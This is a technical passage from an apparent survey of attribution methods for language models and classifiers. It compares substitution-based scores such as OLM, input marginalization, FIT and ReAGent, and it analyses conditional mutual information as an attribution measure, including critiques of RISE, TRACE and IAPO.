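f(x without xᵢ) = Σ_v q(v) · f(x with v in place of xᵢ)

The sum runs over every candidate v, and q is the replacement distribution. The score of unit i is f(x) minus this average. An analyst can estimate the average by drawing n substitutes from q and averaging f over them. If f is a probability, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.05 for 100 draws. If f instead returns the whole next-token distribution, the average is also a distribution, and the analyst can measure the shift as a KL divergence.

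In the comma example, the word "not" would lower the probability to 0.457. But its likelihood in that position is only 0.002, so it moves the average by about 0.001. Unlikely substitutes can damage the text as much as a padding token does, but they have little effect on the average.

Researchers in computer vision had already averaged over replacements for pixels, and in 2020 two groups applied the idea to text. Both drew their substitutes from BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Harbecke and Alt called their version OLM, for occlusion and language modelling. It hides one word, draws 100 substitutes from BERT, and subtracts the correct label's average probability with the substitutes from its probability with the original word. The difference is the word's score, which lies between −1 and 1.

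One test sentence for OLM was "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. BERT's suggested replacements for "forced" included "cold", which left the classifier certain of that label, and "warm", which lowered the probability of a negative label to less than 0.001. "Forced" therefore got a high score from OLM, because a reviewer might have written praise in its place. It got a low score from deletion, because the sentence is still clearly negative without it. A companion measure, OLM-S, uses the standard deviation of the 100 predictions to show how much a position could matter, regardless of which word is there.

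Comparison with alternatives can also produce scores that look wrong. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke's 2021 thesis, gives the example of "good film, but very glum", which the classifier labelled positive. The word "glum" got a positive score only because a typical substitute would have lowered the probability of that label more. In 26 of 100 draws, BERT replaced "glum" with "bad", which reduced the probability of a positive label to 0.003.

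Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with deletion on three tasks, using classifiers built on RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. The average correlation between OLM and deletion scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for grammaticality. Deletion scores correlated more strongly with those from substituting an unknown-word token, at 0.73, 0.64 and 0.35 on the same tasks. The choice of replacement changes the scores, but these correlations can't show which scores are better. Harbecke and Alt say that no general test for explanations exists.

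The correlation on grammaticality is low because BERT tends to correct ungrammatical sentences and seldom breaks grammatical ones. Given "The person confessed responsible", it replaces "confessed" with "was", and the classifier then labels the sentence acceptable. Harbecke found an average relevance score of 0.275 per word in unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in acceptable ones, while deletion and the unknown-word token gave higher relevance scores in the acceptable ones. A sampler that writes only grammatical English is therefore a poor choice when the model's task is to detect errors.

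### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues called their method input marginalization. They also used BERT, but summed over every word with a likelihood above one in 100,000 instead of sampling. They averaged the probabilities before taking log-odds, and this order affects the result. If two equally likely substitutes give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the log-odds of the average is 1.5 bits, while the average of the log-odds is 3.3 bits.

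To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring words one after another with words drawn from BERT, up to 20% of the sentence, and measured how fast the predicted probability fell. A smaller area under the probability curve is better. Over 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. Words that human annotators had labelled neutral in the review dataset got an average score of 0.053 from input marginalization and 0.175 from padding, which fits the idea that padding inflates the scores of unimportant words.

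Kim and colleagues also varied the sampler. Drawing uniformly from BERT's 30,522 tokens gave unusable explanations, and drawing words by their frequency in the training data gave slightly clearer but still misleading ones. In their example, training BERT further on film reviews lowered the score for "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321 and the score for "film" from 0.256 to 0.007. They considered this an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion.

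### Time series

Hospital records pose a related problem, because several measurements arrive at each time step and any of them may have changed the prediction. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT (Feature Importance in Time). FIT keeps the reading it scores and samples the other readings from the same moment:

I = D(P_new ‖ P_old) − D(P_new ‖ P_kept)

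P_old is the prediction before the new readings arrived, and P_new is the prediction with all of them. P_kept is the average prediction when the scored reading is kept and the others are sampled. The score is the part of the shift from P_old to P_new that the scored reading accounts for by itself.

Suppose new readings raise a patient's predicted risk of death from 0.1 to 0.5, a shift of 0.51 nats. If the heart rate alone would raise the risk to 0.4, only 0.02 nats remain unexplained, so the heart rate scores 0.49. If the temperature alone would lower the risk to 0.05, it scores −0.32, because it moves the prediction further from 0.5. Two readings that carry the same information both get full credit, since either one explains the whole shift, whereas occlusion would give both zero.

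The sampler is a recurrent network, which summarises the past in a running state and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next readings. The distribution includes the correlations between readings, so fixing one reading shifts the likely values of the others.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data where the important readings were known. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every important reading ranks above all the unimportant ones. In two simulations where a hidden state decided which reading mattered, FIT scored 0.171 and 0.159, while the best competing methods scored 0.041 and 0.048. In a simpler simulation, where a spike in one series triggered the outcome, FIT scored 0.866, but replacing each reading with another value drawn from the same variable scored 0.932.

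They also tested FIT on records of about 40,000 intensive-care patients. Removing the 50 readings FIT ranked highest for each patient lowered a mortality model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by 0.133. The next-best method produced a drop of 0.095. For a model that predicted treatments, FIT produced a drop of 0.050, and several older methods did better, with drops of up to 0.072.

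These results don't isolate the benefit of realistic sampling. In the hidden-state simulations, a reading counted as important only at the moment the state changed, and FIT's score is designed to measure changes over time. The competing methods often found the right variable but kept scoring it as important after the change.

### Should the replacement fit the other inputs?

BERT's substitutes and FIT's sampled readings both depend on the remaining inputs, as in the conditional version of SHAP. The marginal version samples replacements independently of those inputs. Researchers have disagreed about whether to use conditional or marginal sampling since at least 2019, mainly in work on Shapley values.

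The function that Janzing and colleagues used returns its binary input A and ignores its binary input B. Suppose this time that A and B agree in nine cases out of ten, that each is 1 half the time, and that both are 1 now, so the output is 1.

Independent sampling sets A to 0 half the time, so the average output is 0.5 and A scores 0.5. Conditional sampling draws A given that B is 1, so it restores A to 1 nine times out of ten. The average output is then 0.9, and A scores 0.1, although the output depends only on A. Replacing B has no effect with either sampler.

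Shapley values also use the case where both inputs are missing, in which the expected output is 0.5. Under conditional sampling, adding B raises it to 0.9, because B is good evidence about A. B is therefore credited with 0.4 if it is added before A and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2.

| Sampling | A, replaced alone | B, replaced alone | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
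|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Conditional sampling makes two errors if the aim is to describe the function. Replacing one input at a time gives too little credit to an input that the function uses, and replacing several at once gives credit to an input that it ignores. FIT can make the second error because it samples all readings except the one it scores. If the output is the probability of an alarm and was 0.5 before the readings arrived, FIT gives B a score of 0.59 nats out of a possible 0.69.

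Janzing and colleagues argue that independent sampling, which Lundberg and Lee used as a shortcut, is in principle the right definition, and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake. They reason that explaining an algorithm means asking what happens when someone sets its inputs, and that setting an input by hand removes its dependence on the other inputs.

Defenders of conditional sampling object that independent draws produce impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a record marked "never married" can receive the relationship "husband" from another person. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that the model was not trained on such inputs. According to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), the resulting scores are often incorrect and can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive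 features. For example, a lender's model might never receive an applicant's sex but still infer it from other answers, and independent sampling would then give sex a score of zero.

The disagreement is about whether a model's behaviour on impossible inputs matters. If A and B always agreed, a network that returned A, one that returned B and one that returned 1 only when both were 1 would give identical outputs on all real data, so training couldn't favour one over another. Sampling A and B independently distinguishes between the networks, which is useful to an engineer who worries that one sensor may fail. Someone who expects A and B to keep agreeing could reasonably say that the three networks are the same.

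In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between independent and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and used each kind to rank an applicant's features. Setting the top-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk far more with the independent ranking, because the conditional one had spread credit to features that the model barely used. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse model to it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest.

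Chen and colleagues' argument supports independent sampling when the goal is to explain what a model depends on. In practice, this is hard to accept for text, because words depend on their neighbours far more than the columns of a table do. A word drawn by frequency is likely to be "the" or a comma, which can leave the text as broken as a deletion would. Drawing several missing words separately is worse, since they won't fit each other either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes this problem for a version of SHAP that samples every missing feature separately, but the analysts in that study rated that version the clearest of those they saw.

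### Words that the context gives away

Conditional sampling often restores the original word, as with the "FL" after "Palm Coast". In Harbecke's "good film, but very glum", BERT put the comma back in 84 of 100 draws and the full stop in all of them. If the sampler restores the original with probability r, the average includes the original prediction with weight r, and the score becomes:

score = (1 − r) · [f(x) − average of f over the other substitutes]

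When f is a probability, the score can't exceed 1 − r. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui et al., 2021) gives the example of "a good stepping stone", where BERT predicts "stepping" with probability 0.979, so the word can score at most 0.021 even if the classifier's decision depends entirely on it. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with probability 0.9997, which caps its score at 0.0003. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times. The scores of these words stayed near zero each time, so the low scores came from BERT and had little to do with the classifier.

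This may also explain part of the improvement that Kim and colleagues saw after training BERT on film reviews. A sampler trained on reviews will restore "film" more often, so the word's score will fall even if the classifier uses it as before.

Harbecke accepts the low scores, arguing that a word adds almost no information if the rest of the sentence makes it nearly certain. This is sensible if the score is meant to measure how much a reader learns from the word, but it doesn't show whether the model used it. To study the model, an analyst can exclude the original word from the candidates and rescale the other probabilities. This removes the factor 1 − r, so the score measures what happens when the word is different. However, almost any other word may be odd in a phrase like "stepping stone".

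Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence for input marginalization, because its main test replaced words using BERT, as the method itself does. They repeated this test on the film reviews and added plain deletion as a comparison, which Kim and colleagues had not included. Input marginalization scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words instead, deletion scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473, so each method did better on the test that altered the text the same way it does.

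As a fairer test, Pham and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words from all the reviews and trained new classifiers on what remained, so that the classifiers had learned from text with words missing. The better method in this test is the one whose deletions lower accuracy more. After deletion of the top 10% of words, accuracy was 74.6% with the scores from deletion and 76.2% with those from input marginalization. None of the other comparisons showed a significant difference. They concluded that they had no evidence for preferring input marginalization to deletion.

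The result was different for LIME, which removes about half the words at a time. Filling the gaps with BERT's top suggestions consistently improved LIME on the retraining tests, though not its agreement with words that people had highlighted. This may be because the damage builds up as more words are removed. Deleting a single word barely lowered the classifiers' accuracy, so a realistic substitute could make little difference, but a text that has lost half its words is usually gibberish.

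### Proposing a word without the text that follows

An autoregressive model can supply the replacements itself, which is convenient for data such as fault codes, where BERT can't be used. But it predicts each item only from the items before it. In "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", it predicts the town from "Dave lives in" alone and may well produce Seattle. The prompt then contains "Seattle, FL", so the analyst is again measuring the effect of a damaged text. Only the last item of the context is free of this problem, because nothing follows it. FIT avoids the problem by scoring each reading when it arrives, while it is still the last item.

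One response is to have the model rewrite everything after the substitute, but this also changes other units and so measures a different effect. Another is to correct the proposals using Bayes' rule:

q(v) ∝ P(v | text before) · P(text after | text before, v)

The first factor is the ordinary left-to-right prediction. The second is the probability that the rest of the text would follow the substitute, which the same model can compute with the chain rule. Suppose that only three towns are possible:

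| Town | Probability after "Dave lives in" | Probability that ", FL" follows | Share, left-to-right | Share, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.020 | 0.001 | 65% | 0.4% |
| Miami | 0.010 | 0.5 | 32% | 89% |
| Palm Coast | 0.001 | 0.6 | 3% | 11% |

The correction almost rules out Seattle, but it also raises the chance of restoring "Palm Coast" from 3% to 11%. A left-to-right model that uses the later text therefore has the same weakness as BERT. In general, the more text the sampler uses, the more natural its substitutes are and the more often it returns the original.

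*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses this correction to score prompt tokens. A token's score is the log of the response's probability given the full prompt, minus the log of its average probability over all substitutes for that token. The method needs no second model and has no settings to choose, but it has to compute the probability of the rest of the prompt after each substitute.

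The sampler should choose substitutes using only the prompt, without access to the output being explained. This matters for any two-sided sampler, which reads the text both before and after the gap. Suppose an analyst hides "black" in "The dog is black" to explain "noir" in the French translation. An infilling model that also reads the French sentence will almost always put "black" back, because "noir" reveals the missing word. "Black" would then get a score close to zero, even though it determined the translation.

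### From classifiers to text generators

OLM and input marginalization explained classifiers. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, carried the idea over to models that generate text. For each predicted token, their method works as follows:

1. Give the context tokens random importance scores.
2. Pick 30% of the context tokens at random and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure how much the probability of the predicted token drops. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens according to the drop, and lower the scores of the others by the same amount.
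4. Replace the tokens with the lowest scores. If the model still ranks the original prediction among its top three, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The scores pass through a softmax, so they sum to one. They rank the tokens but don't measure how far any token moved the prediction. RoBERTa uses the text on both sides of each gap but not the predicted token, which comes after the context.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. One task used prompts such as a story that mentions arriving in Tennessee and ends with a stay in "my favorite city", after which the model predicts "Nashville". To test the importance scores, they blanked out random parts of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's score, and measured how far the next-token distribution moved. They reported the logarithm of each result's ratio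 to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than chance. On the city task, ReAGent reached 5.40 when they blanked out the important tokens, and the next-best method, Integrated Gradients, reached 1.87. ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons of averages by task and by model.

It is less clear that the good results come from the replacements being realistic. Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, which produces nonsense. On the same measure, random tokens did better than RoBERTa's on all six models, for example by 5.58 to 2.27 on the smallest GPT model. When the test instead kept the important tokens and blanked out the rest, random tokens still did better on four of the six. RoBERTa was clearly faster, needing between 108 and 364 steps on average, while random tokens needed more than 3,000. The test may favour nonsense, however, because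 a half-blanked vector is also an off-distribution input.

The version in Inseq keeps the 30% replacement rate and stops after at most 3,000 steps.

### What recent work has kept

The argument against deletion is now widely known, but researchers disagree about what to do instead. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME makes with natural text, writing one fluent substitute for each mask instead of averaging over many. On sentiment, toxicity and syntax tasks, it improved on standard LIME by 34% to 135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two groups. These results and those of Pham and colleagues are good evidence for using natural text when a method removes many words at once.

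In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) reject replacement words because, they argue, swapping tokens can also push a text off distribution. Instead, they add random noise to the vector that represents each token. They search for how much noise each token can receive before the model's top prediction changes, then add the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and record how far the predicted probability drops. On six models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method beat occlusion, LIME and a gradient version of SHAP on three tasks. On the city task, its average score was 5.07, and occlusion came second with 3.01.

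Harbecke and Alt would probably object that a noisy vector doesn't correspond to any word, so it is further from real text than any substitution. The comparison also left out ReAGent, and the test again blanked out random parts of token vectors. That is closer to adding noise than to swapping words, so it may favour Noiser for the reason Pham and colleagues identified.

Researchers still often test new methods by deleting tokens or replacing them with filler. *DMDIntel* (2026) checks its scores by replacing the top-ranked tokens with whitespace. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which covers models that take images and text, replaces question tokens with the padding token, the same substitute that made a comma look important in Kim and colleagues' work. A method that uses natural replacements can do badly on such tests because it describes how the model behaves on ordinary text, while the tests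 measure how the model behaves on damaged text.

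## What does conditional mutual information measure as an attribution score?

Resampling a unit gives two predictions, one with the observed unit and one averaged over the items that could have appeared in its place. Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the average KL divergence between the two. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the unit adds no information about the target beyond the rest of the context.

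### Two formulas for one quantity

Let T be the target, U the unit and C the rest of the conditioning context. CMI is the average amount of uncertainty about T that disappears when U becomes known:

I(T; U | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | U, C)

H(T | C) is the entropy of the prediction from the context alone, averaged over contexts. H(T | U, C) is the average entropy when the unit is also known.

For one particular context c, the prediction without the unit is a weighted average of the predictions with it:

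P(t | c) = Σ_u P(u | c) · P(t | u, c)

The first entropy is −Σ_t P(t | c) log P(t | c). Substituting the weighted average for the P(t | c) in front of the logarithm turns this into a sum over u and t, just like the second entropy. The two logarithms then combine into a ratio:

H(T | c) − H(T | U, c) = Σ_u P(u | c) Σ_t P(t | u, c) log [P(t | u, c) / P(t | c)]

The inner sum is D(P(T | u, c) ‖ P(T | c)), the information gain from observing the value u. CMI is therefore this gain averaged over the values of the unit and then over contexts.

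The equality holds only if the prediction with the unit comes first in the divergence. *TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) uses CMI to look for causal links between events in a single sequence. Its definition has the correct order, but the diagram of its algorithm reverses it, which generally changes the score.

### A smaller score for the same response

Suppose the unit is a token that is A or B with equal probability, and the target is whether an event follows. The model gives the event a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Without the token, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.693 nats. With the token, the entropy is 0.325 nats in either case, so the CMI is 0.368 nats.

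Now suppose that A has a probability of 0.99. The model's predictions given A and given B are unchanged, so swapping A for B still lowers the event's probability by 0.8. But the average prediction is now 0.892, with an entropy of 0.342 nats, and the CMI falls to 0.017 nats, less than a twentieth of its former value.

The score falls because CMI weights every value of the unit by its probability. If A is nearly certain, seeing it removes little uncertainty. CMI cannot exceed the unit's entropy, which is only 0.056 nats here. Dividing CMI by the unit's entropy doesn't restore the old score, since the ratio still falls from 0.53 in the first case to 0.31 in the second.

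A low CMI is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a unit. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor sends the wrong code needs the drop of 0.8, which CMI doesn't measure. The CMI of 0.017 is more useful for deciding which codes are worth logging, because it reflects how rarely the code differs from A.

### The observed token and the average over tokens

Conditional mutual information scores a position by averaging over the tokens that could appear there. A user who asks about one particular output usually wants the score of the token that did appear, which is its information gain.

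| | A observed | B observed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, A and B equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Information gain, A has probability 0.99 | 0.0003 | 1.689 | 0.017 |
| Drop in entropy, A has probability 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

In the second row, the average describes neither token well. A raises the prediction only from 0.892 to 0.9, while B lowers it to 0.1. If B appears in a log and the analyst reports the position's CMI, the score won't show that B is the most informative item in the sequence.

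The last row shows that the entropy drop for a single token is not the same as its information gain. The two are equal only on average, although Math and Lienhart write them as equal for one observed event. Entropy can even rise, as when a token moves the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5. The information gain is then 0.51 nats, while the entropy increases by 0.37 nats.

The two kinds of score also have different limits. When the target is a yes-or-no question, CMI can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because that is the most uncertainty such a target can have. Math and Lienhart note this limit in a proof. Yet in their example of a real vehicle's fault codes, some links have strengths above 7, which the caption describes as CMI. These strengths are probably information gains for the observed codes, and those gains aren't capped at ln 2. A code that raises the probability of another from 1 in 1,500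 to near certainty has a gain of about 7.3 nats.

Averaging lowers the score most for rare events. Suppose a fault code appears at a given position once in 1,000 sequences and raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.9. Its information gain is 1.75 nats, but the CMI for whether the code occurs there is only 0.0018 nats. CMI thresholds therefore must be very low when there are many event types. Math and Lienhart accepted any link with an estimated CMI above 0.00003 nats in their main benchmark, which had 1,000 event types.

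### Computing CMI from next-token probabilities

An autoregressive model supplies every probability in the formula. The simplest case is a unit that comes directly before the target:

1. Take a history, meaning everything before the unit.
2. Run the model on the history to get the probability of each possible unit.
3. Append each candidate unit in turn and run the model again to get a prediction of the target.
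4. Average these predictions, weighted by the probabilities from step 2. The result is the prediction without the unit.
5. Compute the KL divergence of each prediction in step 3 from that average, and average the divergences with the same weights.
6. Repeat for N histories and take the mean.

As a formula, with x⁽ˡ⁾ for the l-th history, the estimate is:

Î = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_u P(u | x⁽ˡ⁾) · D(P(T | u, x⁽ˡ⁾) ‖ P(T | x⁽ˡ⁾))

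When the vocabulary is large, an analyst can sample candidates in step 3 instead of trying them all. If the context between the unit and the target stays fixed, the weights in step 2 must account for it, for example by Bayes' rule.

Steps 3 and 4 are needed because a next-token model can't predict the target directly from the history. Given only the history, it predicts the unit, and it has no output for the item that follows an unknown unit. Deleting the unit would give the probability that the target comes immediately after the history, which is a different quantity. The analyst therefore has to fill the unit's position with every candidate, or a sample of them, and average the resulting predictions of the target.

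An outcome that stays the same throughout the sequence is an exception. Math trained a model to estimate the probability of each vehicle failure after every code in the log. The estimate after 49 codes already allows for whatever the fiftieth might be, so it can serve as the prediction without the fiftieth code. One run over the log therefore gives the predictions with and without every code. This requires the model's outputs at neighbouring positions to be consistent with each other, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

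For links between codes, Math instead fills the position with random events, for example drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. In the example where A has a probability of 0.99, using uniform draws instead of the model's own probabilities lowers the baseline from 0.892 to 0.5 and raises the score for an observed A from 0.0003 to 0.368 nats.

The effect of using some other baseline Q in place of the correct average has a simple form:

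Σ_u P(u | c) · D(P(T | u, c) ‖ Q) = Σ_u P(u | c) · D(P(T | u, c) ‖ P(T | c)) + D(P(T | c) ‖ Q)

The last term is never negative, so a wrong baseline always raises the average score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes a KL term of this kind in a score that also uses the network's internal weights and gradients. It masks a token to get the prediction without it. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and masking gives a prediction of 0.3 when the correct average is 0.5. The average score is then 0.455 nats, of which 0.368 comes from the token's information and 0.087 from the mask.

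### Which histories, and which question about the target?

The estimate is an average over histories, so it has sampling error. With a yes-or-no target, each history contributes between 0 and 0.693 nats, so the standard error for 128 histories is at most 0.031 nats. The error is usually much smaller because most contributions are close to zero. Math found that using more histories helped recover true links, but the results barely changed beyond 256.

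The score also depends on where the histories come from. The estimator in *TRACE* draws them from the model, but the paper states in a proof that the method uses the observed history. Suppose a token matters only after a particular warning code, which appears in one history out of 100. Averaged over simulated histories, the token's CMI is 0.0037 nats. For a vehicle whose log contains the warning code, it is 0.368 nats when computed with the observed history. An analyst who wants to explain that vehicle's log should keep the observed history and average only over the token.

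For links between events, *TRACE* and Math's *SEQ2CAUSE* reduce the target to whether the observed next event occurs. This makes the estimate easier to compute but can miss changes in the probabilities of other events. In the earlier fault-code example, replacing one code changed the probabilities of B and C but not that of A. If the original code and its replacement are the only candidates and A came next, the CMI for A is zero, while the CMI for the whole distribution is positive.

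### The model's information and the data's

The estimator takes both the predictions and the probabilities of the candidate units from the model, so it estimates the model's CMI. Math and Lienhart prove that the estimate converges to this quantity as the number of histories grows. The CMI of the process that produced the data can differ, and more sampling from the same model won't bring the estimate any closer to it.

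The model's CMI can differ from the data's even if the model's prediction after each token is exactly right. Suppose A and B are now equally common in a fleet of cars, but the model learned from an older fleet in which A had a probability of 0.99. The data's CMI is then 0.368 nats and the model's is 0.017. If a model ignores a token, its CMI for that token is zero, however informative the token is in the data.

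A third option is to take the contexts from real data and only the predictions from the model. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) defines its score this way. This seems the most sensible choice for explaining a deployed model, since it measures how the model responds to the inputs it actually receives. But it requires a data set in which the unit varies while the rest of the context stays the same, and long prompts almost never repeat.

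### Copies and combinations

CMI scores become harder to interpret when an analyst scores every unit conditional on all the others. Suppose the context contains two exact copies of the A-or-B token. Knowing one copy determines the other, so the other adds no information. Each copy therefore scores zero, even though the pair carries 0.368 nats. Occlusion has the same problem when a prompt states a fact twice.

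Even an inexact copy of a token can lower that token's score. Suppose a second token agrees with the first nine times out of ten, and the model responds only to the first. The second token correctly scores zero, but the first token's score falls from 0.368 to 0.146 nats because the second makes the first easier to guess.

Exclusive-or is the opposite extreme. Its output is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the bits are fair and independent, knowing one leaves the output completely uncertain, and knowing both determines it. Each bit's conditional mutual information with the output, given the other bit, is therefore ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The two scores sum to 1.386 nats, twice the output's entropy. Information theorists call this synergy, because the information is available only from the two bits together.

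The scores do add up if each unit's score treats only the earlier units as known. This is the chain rule for mutual information:

I(T; U₁, U₂ | C) = I(T; U₁ | C) + I(T; U₂ | U₁, C)

| | Each unit given the other | First unit, then second given first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies | 0 and 0 | 0.368 and 0 | 0.368 |
| Exclusive-or of two fair bits | 0.693 and 0.693 | 0 and 0.693 | 0.693 |

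The scores add up to the joint information, but they depend on the order of conditioning. The first copy gets all the credit and the second gets none, while the second bit of the exclusive-or gets credit for information that only the two bits together provide. Shapley values would remove this dependence by averaging over all orders. They give each copy 0.184 nats and each bit 0.347 nats. These scores still sum to the joint information, but they don't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

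*IAPO* (2026) uses the chain-rule version to train language models to reason in fewer tokens. It scores each token of a written-out solution by its CMI with the final answer, given the question and the tokens before it. The paper also claims that, for any budget of k tokens, keeping the k highest-scoring ones preserves as much information about the answer as possible. This is false in general. Suppose the tokens are two fair bits and a third bit that is 1 one time in five, all independent, and the answer consists of the exclusive-or of the first two bits, together with the third. The bits score 0, 0.693 and 0.500 nats, in that order. With a budget of one token, the rule keeps the second bit, which by itself gives no information about the answer, while keeping the third would preserve 0.500 nats.

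Treating several items as one unit is often the simplest remedy. Scored together, the two copies get 0.368 nats and the two bits of the exclusive-or get 0.693 nats. The analyst still has to decide which items to group before computing the scores, which is easy for exact copies but hard for two passages that support the same answer in different words.

### RISE

Sengupta and colleagues propose CMI as a way to explain language models whose prompts repeat themselves, for example because a search system has retrieved several overlapping passages. Their method is called RISE, for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It divides a prompt into blocks, such as instructions, passages and the question, computes each block's CMI given all the others, and divides by the total so that the scores sum to one:

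RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | all other blocks) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | all other blocks)

Each block's score is its CMI divided by the total, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. This division hides how large the CMIs were. Two blocks with CMIs of 0.0002 and 0.0001 nats get scores of 0.67 and 0.33, and so do two blocks with CMIs of 0.2 and 0.1 nats. Sengupta and colleagues report cases where the total is close to zero.

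The RISE paper argues for a different score from the one it defines. In its example, someone asks three people the way to a café. The first recommends a left turn, the second repeats the advice, and the third suggests a different route. The person turns left. The paper argues that a good explanation should credit the first adviser and give the second almost nothing. But CMI gives both of them zero, because each one's advice can be recovered from the other's. The chain rule gives the intended result if the first adviser is scored first.

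This matters for the auditing they have in mind. They consider a prompt that contains the same safety instruction five times, and write that the instruction's importance should not depend on the number of repetitions. Under RISE, an instruction that affects the output gets a positive score if it appears once, but if it appears five times, each copy gets zero. An auditor could easily conclude that the model had stopped following the instruction.

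The formal results have the same problem. According to one, two exact copies both score zero. According to another, adding a redundant block leaves the original blocks' scores unchanged. They can't both be true. If a prompt contains two independent, equally informative facts, each scores 0.5. Adding a copy of the first fact lowers its score to zero and raises the second fact's score to 1.

The main target that Sengupta and colleagues name, the next-token distribution itself, is also a problem because the full prompt determines it exactly. If A and B are equally likely, learning the token removes all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about which distribution the model will produce, even if the event has a probability of 0.51 after A and 0.49 after B. A token drawn from the distribution, which they list as an alternative target, doesn't have this problem.

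The experiments don't make up for these weaknesses. In the first test, Sengupta and colleagues took questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompts without changing the model's output. They measured how well each method preserved its ranking of the blocks, how much its top five blocks overlapped before and after the changes, and how much it split credit between duplicates. The second test used GPT-2 and overlapping passages to measure a "faithfulness gap", the extra drop in the answer's log-probability when they removed the two highest-ranked blocks instead of the two lowest.

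| | RISE | Perturbation | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank stability (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Top-five overlap (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Duplicate-splitting (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Second test: faithfulness gap (higher is better) | 3.79 | 3.79 | −3.15 |
| Second test: splitting across overlaps (lower is better) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.845 |

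The abstract describes RISE as significantly more stable than perturbation methods, but in this table it is far less stable. Sengupta and colleagues reply that its ranking should change because it moves credit away from redundant blocks. This defence would be reasonable if RISE suppressed duplicates best, but attention did better, with RISE ahead of perturbation. The paper nevertheless prints the RISE result in bold.

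A breakdown in the appendix gives very different figures for what appear to be the same three kinds of change. RISE's stability there is between 0.69 and 0.74, and its duplicate-splitting is between 0.06 and 0.10. No average of these could produce 0.31 and 0.50, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no formula for duplicate-splitting, so readers can't check which figures are right.

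In the second test, the "perturbation" method removes one block at a time. Its results match those of RISE to the last printed digit, including the standard deviations, but the paper contrasts RISE only with attention here. The paper mentions several ways to estimate CMI without stating which one it used. Either the two methods ranked the blocks identically in every example that affected the results, or the experiment computed RISE by removing blocks. In both cases, the test gives no reason to prefer RISE to ordinary occlusion.

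In another example, the prompt contained a system instruction, three passages and a question. Perturbation gave the question 0.92 of the credit, and a light version of RISE gave it approximately zero. A CMI of zero would mean that the question makes no difference to the output once the passages are known. That is hard to reconcile with how question answering works, because a passage can answer many questions and the right answer depends on which one the user asked. Sengupta and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as a success, because removing the question disrupts the output whatever the passages contain.

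### Scoring one prompt and one response

The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* doesn't average over tokens or over responses. It is the log-ratio introduced earlier, for one prompt token and the response that the model actually gave:

A = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown)]

Averaging A over the responses to the full prompt gives the token's information gain. Averaging that gain over the tokens that could fill the position gives the CMI for this prompt, and averaging again over prompts gives the CMI as defined above.

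Unlike information gain, A can be negative. In the example where A has a probability of 0.99, the four possible scores are:

| | Event follows | Event doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Token A observed | +0.009 | −0.077 |
| Token B observed | −2.188 | +2.120 |

A negative score means the token made the response less likely than its typical substitutes would have. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token made the response more or less likely.

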